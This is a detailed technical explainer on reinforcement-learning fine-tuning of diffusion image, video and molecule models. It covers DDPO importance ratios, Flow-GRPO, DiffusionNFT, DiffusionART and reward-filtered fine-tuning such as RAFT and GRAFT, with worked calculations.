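PPO needs per-step log-probabilities to compute its importance ratios, which restricts how the model can sample and adds work to training. Several newer methods still sample, score and update in a loop, but don't need these log-probabilities.

### Computing a ratio

The log-probability of one denoising step is $-\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\|^2/2\sigma_t^2$ plus a constant, and the constant cancels in the ratio:

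$$\log \rho_t = \frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_{\text{old}}\|^2 - \|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

In a one-coordinate example with $\sigma_t = 0.1$, the old weights predicted a mean of 0.50, the sampler drew 0.52, and an update then moved the mean to 0.51. The squared distances from the sample to the old and new means are 0.0004 and 0.0001. Dividing their difference, 0.0003, by $2\sigma_t^2 = 0.02$ gives a log-ratio of 0.015, so the step is now about 1.5% more probable than when it was sampled.

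An image has many more coordinates. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers for a 512 × 512 picture. Suppose an update shifts the mean by 1% of $\sigma_t$ in every coordinate. Each coordinate then contributes $0.01z - 0.00005$ to the log-ratio, where $z$ is the standard normal noise the sampler drew for it. The sum over all coordinates has a mean of −0.82 and a standard deviation of about 1.3, so log-ratios within one standard deviation of the mean give ratios from 0.12 to 1.6. If the code averages over the coordinates instead, the standard deviation is about 0.00008 and every ratio is almost exactly 1.

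This explains DDPO's clip range of 0.0001, which Black and colleagues found had to be much smaller than is usual in reinforcement learning. They do not state whether they sum or average over coordinates, but the value makes sense only for an average. With an average, a shift of about 1.3% of $\sigma_t$ per coordinate gives the log-ratio a standard deviation of 0.0001, so clipping begins to matter at shifts of roughly that size. With a sum, a shift of less than a millionth of $\sigma_t$ would have the same effect. Rounding alone could then exceed the clip range, because the squared-error term is around 8,000 and 32-bit arithmetic resolves numbers of that size only to 0.0005 or 0.001.

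An averaged log-ratio is the logarithm of the 16,384th root of the true ratio. That root is so close to 1 that using it as a weight hardly corrects for the difference between the old model and the current one. Its practical effect is to switch off a step's gradient once the model has moved far enough in the rewarded direction. Averaging also makes the gradient 16,384 times smaller, but DDPO's optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels this by rescaling its updates.

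The same arithmetic may account for the much larger clip range of 0.2 that Zhou and colleagues chose for small molecules. If the code sums over the coordinates, a molecule with 200 numbers for its atoms' positions and types reaches a log-ratio of 0.2 when the mean shifts by about 1.4% of $\sigma_t$. The two clip ranges may therefore allow changes of similar size.

### What step densities require

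A sampling step has a probability density only if it is random, but flow-matching models normally sample deterministically by following an ordinary differential equation (ODE). They mix an image $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ as $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, with $t$ running from 1 (pure noise) to 0 during sampling, and train a network to predict the velocity $v = x_0 - \epsilon$, which points from the noise to the image. At each step, the sampler adds the predicted velocity times the step size, $v_\theta \Delta t$, to the current sample.

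Flow-GRPO replaces the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE). With $v$ pointing towards the image, one step of it is

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t + \Big[v_\theta - \frac{g_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon\Big]\Delta t + g_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\; z, \qquad g_t = a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}},$$

where $\hat\epsilon = x_t - (1-t)v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the sample and $z$ is fresh noise. The correction in the bracket removes some extra predicted noise to make room for the fresh noise. The variance of the step is $g_t^2\Delta t$.

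The constant $a$ sets the amount of randomness. If training changes the predicted velocity by a small amount $\Delta v$, the mean of the step moves by $(1 + a^2/2)\,\Delta v\,\Delta t$, while its standard deviation is proportional to $a$. Reducing the randomness therefore makes the ratio more sensitive to the same change in the network. The shift, measured in standard deviations, is also proportional to $\sqrt{(1-t)/t}$, so the same change in velocity produces a shift nine times as large at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 0.9$. A single clip range for all steps is therefore much stricter near the end of denoising.

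Random sampling also takes more steps than deterministic sampling. In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) needed about 40 steps to get stable images from the SDE and only 10 from the ODE. Flow-GRPO's densities are valid only for a simple first-order scheme, so it can't use the more elaborate solvers that make deterministic sampling fast.

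The trajectories that PPO stores also take up memory. For 50 steps on a Stable Diffusion latent, they come to about 3.3 megabytes per image in 32-bit numbers and 0.86 gigabytes for DDPO's batch of 256. Choi and colleagues list this storage among the main drawbacks of step densities, but 0.86 gigabytes is modest compared with a modern GPU's memory. Videos would need more storage because their latents are much larger.

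The gradient passes take more compute. DDPO makes 50 per image, one for each stored step, whereas the ordinary denoising loss lets a trainer choose how many noise levels to use per image. Peak memory can still be low. Black (2023) reports in *ddpo-pytorch* that Stable Diffusion can be fine-tuned with low-rank adapters in less than 10 gigabytes of GPU memory.

Finally, sampling and training must use the same guidance setting. Most text-to-image models rely on classifier-free guidance, in which the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler uses

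$$\tilde\epsilon = w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) + (1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t).$$

A weight $w$ above 1 strengthens the effect of the prompt, and DDPO used 5. This guided prediction determines the mean of each sampled step, so the log-probabilities in training must also use it to describe the same model that made the image. Black and colleagues tested mismatched guidance only on their filtering baseline. The mismatch made no difference after one round of fine-tuning, but performance deteriorated in later rounds. They suspected that each update left the guidance weight badly calibrated, which made the next round's samples worse.

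Guidance doubles the number of network evaluations in both phases, so Choi and colleagues recommend leaving it out of both. Without it, the pretrained model's images are much worse at the start, and training has to recover the lost quality.

### Why the trajectory KL is available and the marginal KL is not

The trajectory KL can be computed because it is a sum over the denoising steps. In the example above, a shift of 1% of $\sigma_t$ in every coordinate adds 0.82 per step, or 41 over 50 steps.

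For the marginal KL, one needs the ratio of the probabilities of the finished image $x_0$ under the two models. This is also an average of trajectory ratios:

$$\frac{p_\theta(x_0)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)} = \mathbb{E}_{x_{1:T} \sim p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_0)}\left[\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T})}\right].$$

Here the average covers all the paths by which the pretrained model could have reached that image. The stored trajectory is one path to the image, and it came from the fine-tuned model. Even with suitable paths, the average would be very hard to estimate. In the same example, the logarithm of a trajectory's ratio has a standard deviation of about 9, so a few rare paths would dominate the average.

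The chain rule for KL divergences shows what the trajectory version adds:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{trajectory}} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{marginal}} + \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)\big)\Big].$$

The second term measures differences between paths that lead to the same output. For example, suppose a toy model draws $x_1$ and then $x_0$ independently from standard normal distributions. Shifting the mean of $x_1$ by one standard deviation gives a trajectory KL of 0.5, although the distribution of the output $x_0$ does not change.

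### Fewer, coarser or selected steps

Taking larger denoising steps is a simple way to reduce the computation PPO needs. Xue and colleagues started from a molecule generator with 500 denoising steps, and their method, DEPPA, moves five noise levels at a time during fine-tuning. The Gaussian formula holds for a jump between any two levels, so the model can take longer steps without being retrained first. This reduces a trajectory to 100 decisions and makes sampling five times faster.

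They also expected coarser steps to improve learning. Errors have fewer chances to accumulate, and longer jumps have larger variance, especially in the middle of denoising, so the model tries more varied molecules. Their ablation supports the saving in compute better than the claim about learning. The average docking score worsened from −8.50 at a step size of 5 to −7.98 at 10 and −7.59 at 20 (lower scores mean stronger predicted binding). Ease of synthesis also declined slightly, while drug-likeness and diversity barely changed. No run used a step size of 1, so the ablation does not show whether coarse steps ever beat the full schedule. Even the coarsest setting was far better than the pretrained model, which scored −1.44.

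Another option is to sample the whole trajectory but train on only part of it. AdaScope, a plug-in introduced in *Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), skips training on the early steps, when the image has little structure, and the late ones, when the reward hardly changes. At each step, it estimates the finished image from the network's noise prediction. It starts training at the step where the match between this estimate and the prompt stops changing erratically, and stops where the estimate's reward levels off. On average, the training window ran from about step 5 to step 32.

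Adding AdaScope to DDPO reduced the time per batch from 4.55 to 2.65 minutes. The time to reach a score of 22 on PickScore, a model of human preferences, fell by more, from 13.2 to 5.37 hours, and the images were somewhat more diverse. The choice of window matters as well as the number of steps. A fixed window from step 5 to step 32 took slightly less time per batch but reached lower rewards than the adaptive one. Finding the end of the adaptive window requires reward scores for unfinished images. A fast image scorer can provide these easily, but with a slow oracle the extra calls could take more time than AdaScope saves.

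### DiffusionNFT

DiffusionNFT, the method of Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, trains on finished images with a modified denoising loss. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images with any sampler, and the oracle scores them. The trainer then turns each score $r$ into a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\lambda = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{r - \bar r}{Z},\,-1,\,1\Big),$$

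where $\bar r$ is the group's mean score and $Z$ sets the scale. With $Z = 0.25$, four signs that score 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5 on the text reader get weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

Next, the trainer adds fresh noise to each finished image, exactly as in ordinary diffusion training. It knows the image and the noise, so it knows the correct velocity $u = x_0 - \epsilon$. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\,\|v^+ - u\|^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\|v^- - u\|^2\big], \qquad v^{\pm} = v_{\text{old}} \pm \beta\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}),$$

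where $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the model that generated the images. The first term fits good images in the usual way. The second fits bad images with a mirror image of the current model, so it pushes the current model in the opposite direction.

The loss is easier to understand in a form that Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionART*, derive. Apart from a constant, it equals $\beta^2\|v_\theta - v_{\text{target}}\|^2$ with

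$$v_{\text{target}} = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2\lambda - 1}{\beta}\,(u - v_{\text{old}}).$$

With $\beta = 1$, the target for the best sign in the example is $u$, as in ordinary denoising training. The target for the two average signs is $v_{\text{old}}$, so they only hold the model in place. The target for the worst sign is as far from $v_{\text{old}}$ as $u$ is, but in the opposite direction. DiffusionNFT thus learns from a sign that reward-filtered fine-tuning would discard.

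This removes most of the requirements that come with using step densities. Sampling can be deterministic, intermediate samples are unnecessary, and each training pass uses one random noise level. The method is still online, since new images come from a model that is updated to follow the one being trained. Zheng and colleagues make this sampling model a running average of the trained model's weights. When they instead copied the latest weights after every iteration, training started quickly but could collapse. When the sampling model hardly changed, training was very slow.

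On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Zheng and colleagues found DiffusionNFT 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO across four tasks. On one of them, GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear with the right attributes, DiffusionNFT went from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score is low partly because it was measured without guidance. Choi and colleagues report that the same pretrained model scores 0.63 with guidance, so some of the improvement is what guidance would have provided anyway.

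### DiffusionART

Wan and colleagues investigated why DiffusionNFT is unstable without its running average. In theory, the good and bad images indicate the same direction of improvement, so either half of the loss should work alone, but in their experiments, training with either half alone collapsed.

They trace this to a mismatch within the model. Let $e$ be the difference between the velocity that would best fit the model's own finished images and the velocity that its sampler actually used. For a perfectly trained model it would be zero. At a given noisy sample, the update is proportional to

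$$2g + (2q - 1)\,e,$$

where $g$ is the direction that improves the reward and $q$ is the average weight $\lambda$ of the images that could lie behind that sample. The good images pull the model towards closing the gap $e$, and the bad images push it towards widening the gap. The two effects cancel only when $q$ is exactly one half. This holds at pure noise, when nothing is known about the image yet, but becomes less accurate as the image emerges.

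The running average helps because it makes $v_{\text{old}}$ lag behind the current model, and the loss pulls the current model back towards $v_{\text{old}}$. When Wan and colleagues sampled from the lagging model but removed the pull from the loss, training still collapsed. They also removed the lag and made two updates per batch, so that the second update pulled the model back towards its weights from before the first. This prevented collapse during the run but made training 15 times slower.

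DiffusionART avoids the mismatch by not using $u$ at all. For each prompt, it computes the covariance between the scores and the finished latents,

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i - \bar r)(x_0^i - \bar x_0),$$

and scales it to a fixed size to get a direction $G(c)$. With two images, this is simply the direction from the worse one to the better one. The model then trains on the noisy samples it actually visited, with the target $v_{\text{old}} + G(c)$ and a squared-error loss. Each batch provides two updates, and the second one again pulls the model back in proportion to how far it has moved.

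Using one direction for every step of every image with the same prompt is crude. At pure noise, this direction matches DiffusionNFT's ideal direction up to scale, but later in denoising the ideal direction depends on what is already in the picture. DiffusionART limits the effect of this approximation by giving noisier steps more weight in the loss. The fixed scaling also means that, with two images, a nearly tied pair pushes the model as strongly as a pair with a clear winner.

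DiffusionART samples deterministically, but it must still store the visited samples, and it uses Flow-GRPO's Gaussian step to measure how far the model has moved. When the KL divergence between the old and new steps, averaged over coordinates, exceeds 0.00001, it drops updates that would increase it further. That threshold corresponds to a shift of about 0.45% of the step's standard deviation in every coordinate, the same order of magnitude as the shift that DDPO's clip range allows.

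On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiffusionART was as efficient as DiffusionNFT with its running average. It matched the reward Flow-GRPO had reached by step 500 in 10 times fewer steps on GenEval, 5.2 times fewer on text rendering and 9.6 times fewer on PickScore. On FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.968 on GenEval after 500 steps, compared with 0.849 for DiffusionNFT and 0.837 for a faster variant of Flow-GRPO. Wan and colleagues had not retuned DiffusionNFT for the larger model, so its lower score supports their point that it needs tuning but does not show how well it would do when tuned.

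The largest differences appeared on HunyuanVideo, a 13-billion-parameter video model. To reach a visual-quality score of 5.5, DiffusionART took 63 GPU hours and DiffusionNFT took 1,401. The fast Flow-GRPO variant improved the match with the prompt but finished with a visual-quality score of 3.1, below the pretrained model's 5.2. Since it made the model worse on a quality it was rewarded for, this baseline is probably badly matched to the task, and the result is weak evidence of how much using step densities hurts training in general.

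DiffusionART also worked with very few oracle scores. In a video run that used only comparisons between pairs of videos, two videos per prompt gave a final visual-quality score of 12.2 in 261 GPU hours, while eight gave 12.1 in 883 GPU hours. Four videos per prompt gave a lower score, 10.9, so differences of this size may be partly random.

### Separating the objective, the likelihood estimate and the sampler

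DiffusionNFT differs from Flow-GRPO in its loss, its sampler and its use of guidance, so a comparison of the two cannot show which change matters. Choi and colleagues varied the objective, the likelihood estimate and the sampler more systematically on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their alternative to step densities keeps the policy-gradient framework but treats the whole image as one action. It estimates the image's log-likelihood as minus its denoising loss, usually at a single random noise level. The importance ratio becomes

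$$\rho \approx \exp\big(\ell_{\text{old}}(x_0) - \ell_\theta(x_0)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the weighted squared error and both models see the same noisy version of the image. If the current model denoises the image better than the old one did, the ratio is above 1.

They combined this estimate with four objectives. The first is the clipped, group-relative objective of Flow-GRPO. The second is a plain policy gradient, which subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't clip or divide by the standard deviation. The third is a proximal version that also penalises distance from the previous model, and the fourth is a regression version that fits the log-ratio to the advantage. All runs in the table used GenEval as the reward and PickScore only as a check. Only one run used guidance in training.

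| Objective | Likelihood estimate | Sampler | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | Step densities | SDE | 0.92 | 21.39 |
| Plain policy gradient | Step densities | SDE with guidance | 0.95 | 22.48 |
| Plain policy gradient | Denoising loss | SDE | 0.90 | 22.00 |
| Plain policy gradient | Denoising loss | ODE | 0.96 | 22.77 |
| Proximal | Denoising loss | SDE | 0.96 | 23.25 |
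| Proximal | Denoising loss | ODE | 0.96 | 22.85 |
| Regression | Denoising loss | SDE | 0.94 | 22.79 |
| Regression | Denoising loss | ODE | 0.96 | 22.97 |
| Clipped, group-relative | Denoising loss | ODE | 0.94 | 22.45 |

With the denoising loss and the ODE sampler, all four objectives scored between 0.94 and 0.96, so the choice of objective made little difference. Clipping did not seem to matter either, although Zhou et al. and Gupta et al. saw late instability without it. Their experiments used step densities, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

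Dropping step densities seems to help mainly by permitting fast deterministic sampling, although Choi and colleagues conclude that the likelihood estimate is the most important factor. In their measurements, the denoising-loss estimate reached a GenEval score of 0.95 about 4.7 times faster than Flow-GRPO when it used the ODE sampler, but only 1.24 times faster when it used the SDE sampler. The sampler therefore accounts for most of the speed-up, roughly in line with the fourfold difference in sampling steps. In the one pair of runs that changed only the estimate, the denoising loss scored slightly lower on GenEval and higher on PickScore.

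Choi and colleagues report that their best method was about 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO and twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT on GenEval. These figures imply that DiffusionNFT was about 2.3 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO, far below the maximum of 25 times that Zheng and colleagues report.

A more accurate likelihood does not seem to explain the success of the denoising loss. Choi and colleagues compared six versions of the loss with different weightings of the noise levels, and only the two that used the weight $(1-t)/t$, which gives the variational bound on the likelihood, did not train stably and perform well. Equal weights worked, as did weights that adapt to the size of the error. The unsuccessful weight emphasises the last, least noisy steps, and step densities under Flow-GRPO's sampler give changes in velocity the same relative weight. Ho and colleagues also got better images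 in ordinary diffusion training by dropping the weights of the bound.

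## Reward-filtered fine-tuning

DiffusionNFT and the policy gradients built on the denoising loss learn from every sample, good or bad. In its plain form, reward-filtered fine-tuning discards the low-scoring samples and trains on the rest with the unmodified denoising loss, so the oracle's score affects training only through the choice of data.

### The algorithm and its versions

For each prompt, the trainer draws $M$ samples from the model, sends them to the oracle and keeps the $K$ with the highest scores, a fraction $a = K/M$. Training on the kept samples takes far less compute than generating the pool. In one experiment, Anil and colleagues drew 100 images for each of 1,600 prompts and kept ten per prompt. By their estimate, generating the 160,000 images took 93% of the compute, and training on the 16,000 kept images took the rest.

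Black and colleagues trace the single-round version for diffusion models to Lee and colleagues (2023), who sampled once from the pretrained model and fine-tuned on the result with reward-dependent weights. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) repeated the filtering over several rounds. They kept the best of $M$ samples for each prompt, fine-tuned on these, and sampled again from the updated model, continuing until the reward stopped rising. They developed the method mainly for language models but also tried it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes poor images at 256 by 256 pixels. With ten object names as prompts and an aesthetic predictor as the reward, the average aesthetic score at that size rose from 4.63 to 6.14.

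Black and colleagues used a similar loop as a baseline for DDPO. They derived it from reward-weighted regression, which multiplies each sample's denoising loss by a weight, usually $\exp(\beta r)$ divided by a normalising constant. The filter instead uses a weight of 1 for rewards above a threshold and 0 for those below it. In each round they drew 10,000 images, kept the top 10% for each prompt, and made 400 updates with 128 images each. The two kinds of weight performed about equally well, so they preferred the filter because it was simpler and needed fewer resources. They set the threshold separately for each prompt because a single threshold would fill the training set with images for easy prompts.

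*CRAFT* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) widens the pool of images before filtering it. A language model rewrote 10,000 prompts in more descriptive forms, and the image model SDXL generated at least 50,000 candidates from the originals and the rewrites. Three learned scorers, two for human preference and one for aesthetics, rated each image against the original prompt. The first filter kept a prompt's images only if an image from a rewrite beat the original's image on all three scores. This left 2,312 images, of which Sun and colleagues kept the 100 with the highest weighted score. They then trained the model on each image paired with its original prompt, so that it learned to produce from a short prompt what it previously produced only from a detailed one.

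CRAFT also multiplies each kept image's loss by its advantage within its group. On HPSv2.1, one of the two preference scorers, SDXL went from 27.95 to 30.91 with plain fine-tuning on the 100 images and to 32.18 with the advantage weights. Filtering accounts for about 70% of the gain, and the proportion is the same on ImageReward, a scorer not used in the selection. Using exactly the top 100 images seems less important. In an ablation, the model scored 33.23 when trained on those images and 33.10 when trained on 500 picked at random from the 2,312. The comparison is rough because the number of training steps differed between these runs.

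CRAFT takes more compute than its small training set suggests. Fine-tuning SDXL took about 4 hours on an H100 GPU, but generating and filtering the candidates took about 20. Sun and colleagues also present a proof that their loss optimises a lower bound on a group-based reinforcement-learning objective. However, they treat the variational bound on the likelihood as exact and drop second-order terms, so the proof establishes an approximation for small updates rather than a true bound.

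### The distribution of the kept samples

Anil and colleagues call their general form of the method GRAFT. Their proof that the kept samples solve the KL-regularised problem with a reshaped reward is short. Let $A(x)$ be the probability that a sample $x$ passes the filter, averaged over the other samples that might be in its pool. By Bayes' rule, the kept samples have the density

$$p_{\text{kept}}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,A(x)}{a}, \qquad a = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{ref}}}[A(x)].$$

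The optimum of the regularised objective with some reward $\hat r$ is proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(x)\exp(\hat r(x)/\alpha)$. The two distributions are the same if

$$\frac{\hat r(x)}{\alpha} = \log A(x),$$

which completes the proof. The penalty here is the marginal KL, and the filter needs no likelihoods to apply it because it draws its candidates from $p_{\text{ref}}$ itself.

For top-$K$ selection, the reshaped reward $\hat r$ has an explicit formula. Let $F(r)$ be the share of the model's samples for a prompt that score below $r$, and assume that no two scores are equal. Each of the other $M-1$ samples beats $x$ with probability $1-F$, and $x$ passes if at most $K-1$ of them do. Therefore

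$$\frac{\hat r(x)}{\alpha} = \log \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \binom{M-1}{k} F(r(x))^{M-1-k}\,\big(1-F(r(x))\big)^{k}.$$

With $K = M$, the sum is 1 and filtering has no effect. With $K = 1$, only the first term remains, and the reshaped reward is $(M-1)\log F(r)$. Anil and colleagues mistakenly print $M \log F(r)$ in their main text, but they correctly give $\log F(r)$ for the case where one of two samples survives.

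The oracle's score enters this formula only through $F$, so a sample's chance of passing the filter depends on its rank, not on the size of the gaps between scores. When the trainer keeps the best of four, a sample at the top is eight times as likely to pass as a median one ($0.5^3 = 1/8$), but only 1.4 times as likely as one at the 90th percentile. Dong and colleagues count this insensitivity to the scale of the reward as an advantage over PPO. It also makes filtering similar to reward clipping, since a sample with an extreme score is only slightly more likely to pass than one with a high score.

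The lemma guarantees little, since it holds for any filter, even one that keeps samples at random. This is because it defines $\hat r$ as whatever reward would explain the selection. The lemma also describes only the training data. How closely the fine-tuned model matches that data depends on the network, the number of kept samples and the length of training.

### The KL cost of a filter

The density of the kept samples also shows how far selection moves the distribution:

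$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{kept}}\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \ln\frac1a + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{kept}}}[\ln A(x)].$$

The second term is never positive, so the KL is at most $\ln(1/a)$. It reaches this maximum when the pool is so large that the threshold is effectively fixed and each sample is certain either to pass or to fail. Keeping 10% then gives a KL of $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In a small pool, a mediocre sample sometimes passes because the others are worse, which makes the filter milder. Keeping the best of $M$ samples gives a KL of $\ln M - (M-1)/M$. For the best of four, this is 0.64 nats, compared with 1.39 for a fixed threshold that keeps the same 25%.

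Anil and colleagues tried several filters on Stable Diffusion 2. Their oracle was VQAScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The table compares each filter's result with its KL divergence and the gain it would produce if scores followed a standard normal distribution. The pretrained model's VQAScore was 66.32 out of 100.

| Filter | Kept fraction | KL cost (nats) | Gain for normal scores (standard deviations) | Measured gain in VQAScore |
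|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 25% | 0.64 | 1.03 | 3.09 |
| Top 25 of 100 | 25% | 1.23 | 1.26 | 3.70 |
| Best of 100 | 1% | 3.62 | 2.51 | 4.88 |

The measured gains are in the expected order but grow more slowly than the theoretical ones. Going from four samples per prompt to 100 takes 25 times as many oracle calls but raises the gain by only 58%. Dong and colleagues explain diminishing returns more generally by showing that, for a reward with a bounded range, the advantage of the best of $M$ samples over the average grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log M}$.

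For the same KL, the exponential weights of reward-weighted regression raise the mean score more than a filter does. If scores are standard normal, keeping the top 10% gives a KL of 2.30 nats and raises the mean by 1.755 standard deviations. Exponential weights with the same KL raise it by 2.15, because they shift the whole distribution without narrowing it, while the filter also reduces the spread. However, exponential weights at this strength concentrate on a few samples, leaving an effective sample size of 1% of the batch, compared with 10% for the filter. This may be one reason why the two schemes performed about equally for Black and colleagues.

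### One offline round or several rounds

Lee and colleagues, Anil and colleagues in their image experiments, and Sun and colleagues draw their candidates from the fixed pretrained model. This offline version suits slow oracles because the trainer can generate all the samples first and have them scored in parallel, for example in a single laboratory batch. But the candidates don't improve as training proceeds. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect that online reinforcement learning could reach higher final performance.

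RAFT and the baseline of Black and colleagues repeat the filtering in rounds, each time drawing new candidates from the improved model. This is only partly online, since each batch is used for hundreds of updates while the model changes. PPO would need importance ratios to correct for this, but filtering does not, because the model imitates the kept samples regardless of which model produced them. The samples can even come from a different model. In a language-model experiment, Dong and colleagues trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on filtered outputs from one with 7 billion. It reached an average reward of 0.74, compared with 0.21 when it learned from its own outputs.

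In principle, using several rounds also takes fewer oracle calls. If the model reproduced the kept samples' distribution perfectly, keeping the top 10% twice would give the top 1% of the original distribution. Each round takes ten calls per kept sample, so two rounds take 20 calls per final sample, whereas a single filter at 1% takes 100.

An actual model can only approximate the kept samples, and the approximation can stop progress. Suppose that a model's scores follow $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, that the trainer keeps the top 10%, and that fine-tuning produces a model whose scores follow a normal distribution with exactly the mean and variance of the kept ones. The threshold is $z = 1.282$. With $\varphi$ for the standard normal density, the kept scores have

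$$\text{mean} = \frac{\varphi(z)}{0.1} = 1.755, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 + 1.282 \times 1.755 - 1.755^2 = 0.169.$$

Their standard deviation is 0.41, so the next round starts with less than half the variation and gains less than half as much. The mean goes from 0 to 1.755, 2.48, 2.77 and 2.90, and approaches

$$\frac{1.755}{1 - 0.411} = 2.98.$$

Further rounds cannot raise the mean past this limit. They keep narrowing the distribution, and each later round adds about 0.9 nats of divergence from the original scores with almost no gain in reward. A gentler filter lowers the limit. If the trainer keeps half the samples each round, the mean stalls at 2.01.

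This example probably exaggerates the problem. In Dong and colleagues' experiment with small images, the average aesthetic score rose by 1.51, more than three times the original spread of 0.44, and the spread afterwards was 0.49. A neural network can generalize from the kept samples to images unlike any of them, which the refitted normal distribution cannot do. Still, the example shows why repeated filtering needs a source of new variation.

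Black and colleagues varied the number of rounds while keeping the total number of images and the 400 updates per round the same. Adding rounds improved the results up to a point and then made them worse, and filtering did not match DDPO's final reward with any number of rounds. Overfitting may explain part of the decline, since 400 updates use each kept image about 51 times when a round has 10,000 images and would use each one 512 times if it had 1,000.

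### Guidance over several rounds

Repeated rounds can also compound the effect of classifier-free guidance. Let $d$ be the difference between the network's prediction with the prompt and its prediction without it. Sampling with a guidance weight of 5 adds $5d$ to the prediction without the prompt, so the kept images roughly resemble unguided samples from a network whose difference is $5d$. If the denoising loss trains only the prediction with the prompt, it pulls $d$ towards $5d$, and the next round of sampling multiplies this larger difference by 5.

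In a simplified calculation where each round closes 10% of the gap between $d$ and $5d$ and leaves the prediction without the prompt unchanged, the difference grows by a factor of 1.4 per round. Relative to the original network, the effective guidance weight rises from 5 to 7, 9.8 and 13.7 over three rounds, although the setting in the code is still 5. Excessive guidance distorts the images, and the next round trains on these distorted images. This would explain the decline that Black and colleagues saw after the first round.

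They fix this by putting the guided prediction into the denoising loss, with the same fixed weight as in sampling. The loss then fits the combination that the sampler will use, so the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions isn't amplified a second time. A single offline round seems to work without this change. Anil and colleagues sampled with a guidance weight of 7.5, ran the standard training script and still improved the model.

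### Empty pools, ties and lost variety

If one image in 1,000 satisfies a prompt, more than 90% of pools of 100 images will contain none that do. A graded score still helps, because the best failures may be closer to the goal, and training on them can make a success more likely in the next round. With a pass-or-fail oracle, the filter can't rank the images if every image fails. The other options are to rely on what the model learns from easier prompts, as happened with the dolphin on a bike, or to generate candidates differently, as CRAFT does by rewriting prompts.

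Pass-or-fail oracles also create ties. If 5% of samples pass, a filter that keeps the best of four keeps a failure in 81% of groups, and the model trains on it as if it were a good example. Only 19% of the kept samples pass, up from 5% before filtering. The top-$K$ rule of Anil and colleagues, taken literally, can fail to filter out anything, because it accepts every sample whose score is at least as high as those of more than a fraction $1 - K/M$ of the pool. If 95 of 100 samples share the lowest score and the trainer wants the top ten, all 100 qualify. Anil and colleagues therefore use a separate rule for binary rewards, which accepts only samples that pass.

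Repeated samples also cause a problem. When a model often produces the same good molecule, the kept set contains many copies of it, and training makes that molecule even more common. Anil and colleagues observed this with a model trained on QM9. When they trained on all stable molecules, including duplicates, the model remained good at producing stable molecules but soon made only a small subset of those it had made before.

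They prevent this by keeping one randomly chosen copy of each distinct molecule. If $N(x)$ is the number of copies of $x$ in the pool, each copy of a stable molecule passes with probability $1/N(x)$, and the lemma gives

$$\frac{\hat r(x)}{\alpha} = \log \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N(x)}\right]$$

for stable molecules and $-\infty$ for unstable ones. Common molecules thus receive a lower reshaped reward. In a pool with 50 copies of one stable molecule and one copy each of ten others, the first makes up 83% of the training set without de-duplication and 9% with it. As the pool grows, the kept set approaches an equal share for every stable molecule the model can produce. With this rule, the share of distinct molecules in the model's output stayed close to the original 95.6%.

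The method works for molecules because software can detect when two molecules have the same structure. Two generated images are almost never identical, even when they show the same scene in the same style, so an image filter would need a similarity measure and a threshold for treating two images as duplicates.

### Filtering partly denoised samples

P-GRAFT, also from Anil and colleagues, applies the filter at an intermediate point of the denoising trajectory. The trainer generates samples with the pretrained model and saves one intermediate sample $x_t$ from each trajectory. The oracle scores only the finished output, and the trainer keeps $x_t$ if that output passes. Fine-tuning then covers only the noise levels from pure noise down to $t$. At generation time, the fine-tuned model denoises as far as $t$ and the pretrained model finishes.

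The same lemma applies, with a reshaped reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that $x_t$ leads to an output that passes the filter. If $x_t$ is independent of the final score, the filter selects at random and the output distribution does not change. If $x_t$ determines the score, P-GRAFT has the same target as GRAFT. In all other cases, its target lies between the pretrained distribution and GRAFT's target.

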